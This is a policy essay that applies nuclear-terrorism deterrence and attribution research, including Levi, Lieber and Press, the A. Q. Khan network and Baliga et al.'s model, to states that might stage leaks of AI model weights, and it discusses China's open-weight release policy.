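The closest precedent for deliberately ignoring a state's intent comes from nuclear terrorism. Terrorists are very unlikely to make highly enriched uranium or plutonium themselves, so they would have to get it from a state's stockpile. Matthew Bunn of Harvard explains in *Preventing a Nuclear 9/11*, a chapter in a Tobin Project collection, that the plutonium for a crude bomb would be little bigger than a drinks can, so border guards would have great difficulty finding it.

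Robert Gallucci, who had negotiated a 1994 nuclear agreement with North Korea for the United States, proposed a policy of "expanded deterrence" in *Averting Nuclear Catastrophe* (2006). Terrorists bent on a nuclear attack might not fear retaliation, and attacking them first is risky and often difficult, so he wanted the United States to threaten the states whose weapons or material the terrorists used. The threat would apply whether a state handed over a bomb on purpose or let it leak by accident.

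This is like making a developer pay for every leak. The United States would have to trace the material to a state, but not work out what that state's leaders wanted. A leader planning a secret transfer could not escape punishment by faking a theft, and a careless leader would have a reason to improve security.

*Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* (2011) makes the case in terms of negligence. Terrorists directly cause an attack, but the victim may be unable to punish them. The victim can punish the state that failed to secure its material, which is an indirect cause. The article compares this to American cases on "negligent entrustment", in which a gun owner is liable for giving a gun to someone who is likely to misuse it. The comparison is loose, since a state whose uranium is stolen has not entrusted it to anyone.

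American policy moved closer to Gallucci's position. In October 2006 President George W. Bush said the United States would hold North Korea "accountable" for transferring nuclear weapons or material. In February 2008 his national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, extended the warning to any state that supported or enabled terrorists' efforts to get such weapons. Levi (2008) notes in *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism* that this seemed to include a state that lost control of its weapons by accident. Joe Biden, then a senator, had proposed in 2007 to hold states accountable for wilfully neglecting nuclear security as well as for helping terrorists directly.

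### Why a threat might make a state hide a theft

Michael Levi, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that threatening countries such as Russia and Pakistan would make a nuclear attack more likely. Both countries faced terrorists of their own, which already gave them a much stronger reason to guard their material than any American threat could. A threat of military retaliation against Russia was also hard to believe. And such threats would discourage both countries from letting American experts into their nuclear sites, since what the experts learned there might later help trace a bomb.

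Levi's most important objection is that a government that expects retaliation might not report a theft. If it found uranium missing, it could ask other countries to help recover it, but that warning would identify the source if terrorists later used the uranium. The government might prefer to search alone and hope that nobody could trace the bomb.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that retaliation would cost the state $10 billion. If it stays silent, there is a 50% chance of an attack and a 30% chance that investigators then trace the material, so silence costs an average of 0.5 × 0.3 × $10 billion, or $1.5 billion. A warning cuts the chance of an attack to 20% but identifies the state as the source, so it costs an average of 0.2 × $10 billion, or $2 billion. The state does better by staying silent, although this makes an attack much more likely. If investigators could trace the material 90%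 of the time, silence would cost $4.5 billion and the state would do better to give the warning. The two choices cost the same when the chance of tracing is 40%.

Levi wanted the United States to promise that a state reporting a theft would suffer no consequences, and to persuade other possible targets to promise the same. He considered punishing only states that concealed a theft, but thought it would be extremely difficult to find out which officials had known about it. A separate penalty for hiding stolen weights would face the same serious problem. A court can question a company's managers about what they knew, but a foreign government can refuse to let its officials answer.

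Levi made an exception for North Korea. He thought its leaders might sell a bomb if they did not fear retaliation, but he saw no such incentive for the leaders of any other nuclear state at the time. The United States also had relatively good information for tracing North Korean material, so North Korea had less to gain by hiding a theft. Levi thought it extraordinarily unlikely that anyone could establish with certainty whether North Korea's leaders had authorised a transfer, so they would have a large loophole if the United States retaliated only after proving intent.

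Levi therefore recommended retaliating on strong but imperfect evidence, whether or not North Korea's leaders had approved the transfer. The response would be milder if North Korea helped to stop an attack. He acknowledged that retaliation could mean attacking a country that had been robbed, and proposed striking military and industrial targets without using nuclear weapons.

For model weights, Levi's argument suggests ignoring a state's claims about intent when the state has a real motive to stage a leak and investigators can usually trace the file. If most leaks are thefts and the state would welcome help, promising not to punish honest reports may do more good.

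### How often investigators find the culprit

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press thought strategists worried too much about anonymous attacks. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), they used records of non-nuclear terrorism to estimate how often investigators identify the attackers. Their Belfer Center summary, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, gives a rate of 73% for attacks with many deaths and 97% for attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or a major ally.

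The second figure comes from only 37 attacks, of which investigators solved 36 (Lieber and Press 2013, *The Sham of All Fears*). If the true rate were 88%, investigators would still have about a 5% chance of doing at least that well. The more people an attack killed, the more likely investigators were to identify the group behind it, presumably because governments tried harder.

Lieber and Press relied on a short list of suspects to get from the terrorist group to its sponsor. Few countries sponsor terrorism, most terrorist groups have only one or two sponsors, and Pakistan was the only sponsor with a nuclear bomb or enough material to make one. A state that gave away a bomb would also want to give it to a group it had worked with for years, which would make the connection easier to find. They expected the proof to come mainly from intercepted calls, informants and allies' tips, not from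 laboratory tests on the material.

A reader named JohnTh asked whether a state could avoid serious punishment by blaming a small, expendable part of its security forces. Press replied with an imaginary briefing in which an Iranian official proposes to give Hezbollah two bombs and then say that a rogue commander stole them. Press predicted that Iran's leader would have the official hanged, arguing that no sane leader would bet the country's survival on a furious enemy believing the excuse.

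This argument is convincing for an attack that destroys a city, but much less so for a model leak, which may harm nobody for months. The victims' governments would have less reason to mount a huge investigation and would be less willing to punish a state that might be innocent. The 97% figure also measures how often investigators named a terrorist group, not how often they proved that a government had given the group an order.

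### The A. Q. Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan ran Pakistan's main uranium enrichment laboratory and became a national hero for helping the country build a bomb. He also supplied enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through a network of middlemen and workshops in several countries. In October 2003 American and British intelligence had a ship diverted to Italy, where inspectors found Libya-bound parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Libya soon gave up its weapons programme and revealed much of what Khan had sold it.

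In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television and said that the government had not authorised the sales. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan kept Khan under house arrest for five years but did not let American or UN inspectors question him directly. The United States needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda and in Afghanistan. It publicly accepted that Pakistan's leaders had not been involved, and in 2004 it made Pakistan a major non-NATO ally.

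In 2003, inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium on equipment in Iran, which raised the suspicion that Iran had made the uranium. Iran said the traces had arrived on imported parts. Pakistan sent centrifuge components to the UN's nuclear inspectors for comparison, and the results in 2005 largely supported Iran's explanation. Physical tracing worked well for finding where the traces came from, but it could not show whether anyone in Pakistan's government had approved exporting the parts.

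Khan changed his story in 2008, saying that the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000 and that Musharraf must have known. Musharraf's side denied it. Khan had an obvious reason to shift the blame, but he also had a reason to protect the government in 2004, when it could have put him on trial. He died in 2021, and it is still unclear from the public record how much Pakistan's leaders knew.

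Under the Articles on State Responsibility, Pakistan would have had trouble disowning Khan's sales if he used his official position to make them, even against orders. Pakistan's account that he traded for private gain makes the sales look less like official acts. Pakistan had also never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had not promised under that treaty to keep the technology to itself. An enforcer who proved that the sales were Pakistan's act might still have had no treaty breach to punish.

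The Security Council responded in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to secure its nuclear material and outlaw trafficking in it. A state can break this rule without intending a leak. A treaty on model weights could include a similar duty from the start.

This case makes Press's confidence look less justified. Pakistan blamed one man and avoided serious punishment, even though investigators had traced the equipment. However, nobody had died in an attack, and the United States had strong reasons to accept the excuse. An enforcer that depends on an accused country for something else may not challenge it over a leaked model either.

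### Deterrence with several suspects

Baliga and colleagues built a mathematical model of deterrence when the victim is unsure who attacked, with one defender and several possible attackers. At most one attacker at a time gets an opportunity to attack, and decides whether to use it. The defender then sees a signal, meaning all the evidence about whether an attack took place and who was responsible. The signal can wrongly indicate an attack that never happened, miss a real one, or point to the wrong attacker.

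The defender wants to punish only the guilty. Let *β* be the probability that a suspect is guilty, given the signal, and let *y* be the defender's benefit from punishing a guilty suspect, measured against the cost of punishing an innocent one. The defender retaliates if:

*y* > 1 − *β*

If *y* is 0.25, for example, the defender must be more than 75% sure. An attacker attacks if the gain, divided by the harm it would suffer from retaliation, is greater than the amount by which attacking raises the probability of retaliation.

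If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender will suspect it more after each attack and suspect the others less. The others then face less retaliation and attack more often too. Alexander Wolitzky told MIT News that if America always blames Russia and China first, North Korea and Iran can attack with impunity.

Better evidence can make this worse. In one of the paper's examples, the defender faces a single attacker and is willing to retaliate when it is at least 50% sure it was attacked. An alarm sounds 75% of the time when there is an attack and 25% of the time when there isn't. The attacker's gain from an attack is a third of its loss from retaliation.

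The attacker attacks at a quarter of its opportunities. Out of 1,200 opportunities, it attacks 300 times and triggers 225 alarms, while the other 900 produce 225 false alarms. Half of all alarms are therefore real. The defender retaliates after two-thirds of all alarms, which is just enough to make attacking no better than holding back.

Now suppose the defender learns to recognise a piece of code that only this attacker uses, finds it in a quarter of all attacks, and retaliates whenever it does. If there were still 300 attacks, those without the code would trigger 150 alarms, alongside 225 false ones. An alarm without the code would then be only 40% likely to be real, so the defender would not retaliate. Retaliating against a quarter of attacks is not enough to deter an attacker whose gain is a third of the cost. The attacker therefore attacks more often, in 400 of the 1,200 opportunities,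 at which point an alarm without the code is again 50% likely to be real.

An enforcer that became better at intercepting orders to release weights might have the same problem. It could confidently punish a state whenever it intercepted an order. But when it found none, it would be more inclined to believe the state's denial, so a state whose orders it could not intercept might be safer from punishment than before.

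In a second example, Baliga and colleagues imagine Iran as the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia as possible attackers. Iran at first misses a third of Israeli attacks, then improves its detection to catch them all. But the newly detected attacks look as if they came from Saudi Arabia. Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked, so it can no longer rely on evidence against Saudi Arabia and stops retaliating against it. Saudi Arabia then attacks more, which makes evidence against Israel less reliable too. In the end Iran retaliates against neither country, and both attack at every opportunity, up from 80% of opportunities for Israel and 50% for Saudi Arabia.

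Some improvements always help in the model. One is reducing false alarms. Another is detecting more attacks whose source is clear.

### Several suspects for one leak

Suppose the weights of a model from country A appear online, and A blames hackers from country B. An insider or a careless employee could have leaked them instead. The enforcer will punish a country only if that country is at least 60% likely to be responsible. The numbers below are invented. The first three columns give the yearly chance of each kind of leak.

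| | A stages a leak | B's hackers publish the weights | Insider or accident | Probability that A staged a given leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 3% | 1% | 1% | 60% |
| B's hackers become more active | 3% | 3% | 1% | 43% |
| A's developers improve their security | 3% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 75% |

At first, the enforcer punishes A. When B's hackers become more active, each country is only 43% likely to be responsible, so the enforcer punishes neither and both have less reason to hold back. The table keeps A's behaviour fixed, but in practice A would probably stage more leaks once it was safe, until A looked suspicious again.

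A leak caused by an accident or a lone insider is like a false alarm, because no state chose it. Better security would make such leaks rarer and a state's denials less believable. Duties to secure weights therefore help to deter staged leaks even when nobody can prove a breach of those duties. But a government that wants to stage leaks has a reason to tolerate poor security at its developers, since frequent accidents make its denials more believable.

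A government that stages a leak could also plant evidence against another country. Baliga and colleagues find that an attacker is most likely to imitate countries that are already aggressive and easy to identify. They cite American officials' claim that Russia's military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. A government staging a leak would probably blame a country with a long record of hacking AI companies.

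The model also suggests that the enforcer should announce in advance how it will respond to different kinds of evidence. An enforcer that can commit to its responses deters every attacker at least as well as one that decides afterwards. But it should not promise to be harsher after every signal, because when the evidence is especially ambiguous, the best policy may be to retaliate less than it would have without the commitment. For example, an enforcer might promise to act if A refused inspectors access to the logs, but not if the only evidence were a rumour.

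These results depend on the assumption that the defender wants to punish only the guilty. A government might blame a rival in the AI industry on weak evidence, and the Khan case suggests that it might excuse a useful partner despite strong evidence. A group of states with different interests might judge more fairly but would find it harder to agree.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear material is scarce, and someone has to carry it out of a building. Stealing it leaves a shortfall that inspectors may notice, whereas stealing weights does not. A shortfall doesn't prove theft, however. Bunn points out that the United States could not account for about two tons of plutonium that probably nobody had stolen. Recovering stolen uranium also removes the danger, but recovering one copy of stolen weights does little good if others exist.

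A warning is therefore worth less after a theft of weights. In the earlier example, warning other governments cut the chance of a nuclear attack from 50% to 20%. If a warning about stolen weights cut the chance of publication only from 50% to 45%, and the penalty were still $10 billion, warning would cost the state $4.5 billion on average. The state would then stay silent unless investigators could trace the file more than 90% of the time.

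An ownership test should identify a famous model's developer more often than that. Most countries with leading developers are therefore more like North Korea than Russia in Levi's analysis, because they could seldom hide where a leaked model came from. If tracing were certain, staying silent would cost a government $5 billion, slightly more than giving a warning. But a government could still gamble that the thief will never publish the weights, or will retrain the model until it is hard to recognise.

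Investigators might know within hours whose model has leaked but never learn who released it. After a nuclear explosion, they could have trouble finding out both where the material came from and who released it. A rule that holds states responsible regardless of intent is therefore more practical for weights than for uranium, though punishing a state whose weights were stolen would be no fairer than punishing one whose uranium was stolen.

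The biggest difference is that a government that wants a model's weights in circulation can usually let the developer publish them, while no government could openly give terrorists a bomb and expect to avoid retaliation.

### China and open release

China currently has little need to deny releasing model weights. Chinese companies publish some of the best open-weight models under their own names, and President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness" in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, warns in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) against reading this as unconditional support, because Xi also called for stronger control of AI's risks. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness with control.

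Webster is confident that the Chinese government could stop companies in the country from releasing weights. It has let them continue partly because open models win foreign users for Chinese technology and help startups attract investors and staff. Open models also put pressure on the prices of American companies, whose government restricts China's access to chips. The Chinese government would lose many of these benefits if it staged a leak.

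A model release is not attributable to China under the *Nicaragua* test just because the Chinese government tolerates it. Encouraging openness is different from instructing a company to publish a particular model, and being able to stop a company is different from controlling what it does. A foreign government that objected to a Chinese release would have a stronger complaint if a treaty required states to prevent such releases.

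Webster suggests several events that could change China's policy. A released model might help criminals attack important computer systems, or a laboratory might show that a model could help create a new pathogen. A disaster involving a Chinese model could also damage China's reputation, as the Covid-19 pandemic did. Because the leading Chinese models are about six months behind the leading American ones, officials may expect to see such dangers in the United States first. Even then, they might require safer training or stronger refusals instead of banning open releases.

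A company can also withhold a model's weights for its own reasons, and one that can freely reverse that decision has no need to fake a theft. Alibaba kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 on its own servers, probably to sell cloud services, then resumed publishing weights for its top models with Qwen 3.8.

If Beijing banned the release of its most dangerous models, a Chinese company might stage a leak to get around the ban. To enforce the ban, Beijing could seize the company's logs and question its staff, which no foreign government could do. If China instead promised other countries that it would prevent such releases, Beijing itself might have a reason to order a leak and deny it. The other countries would then depend on Beijing, a suspect, for most of the evidence.

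Sanctions could create the same incentive without any ban. A government that expected foreign countries to punish its companies for publishing a model might prefer a leak. But it would have to arrange the leak before the model came out, because once a company has announced a release, nobody will believe the weights were stolen.
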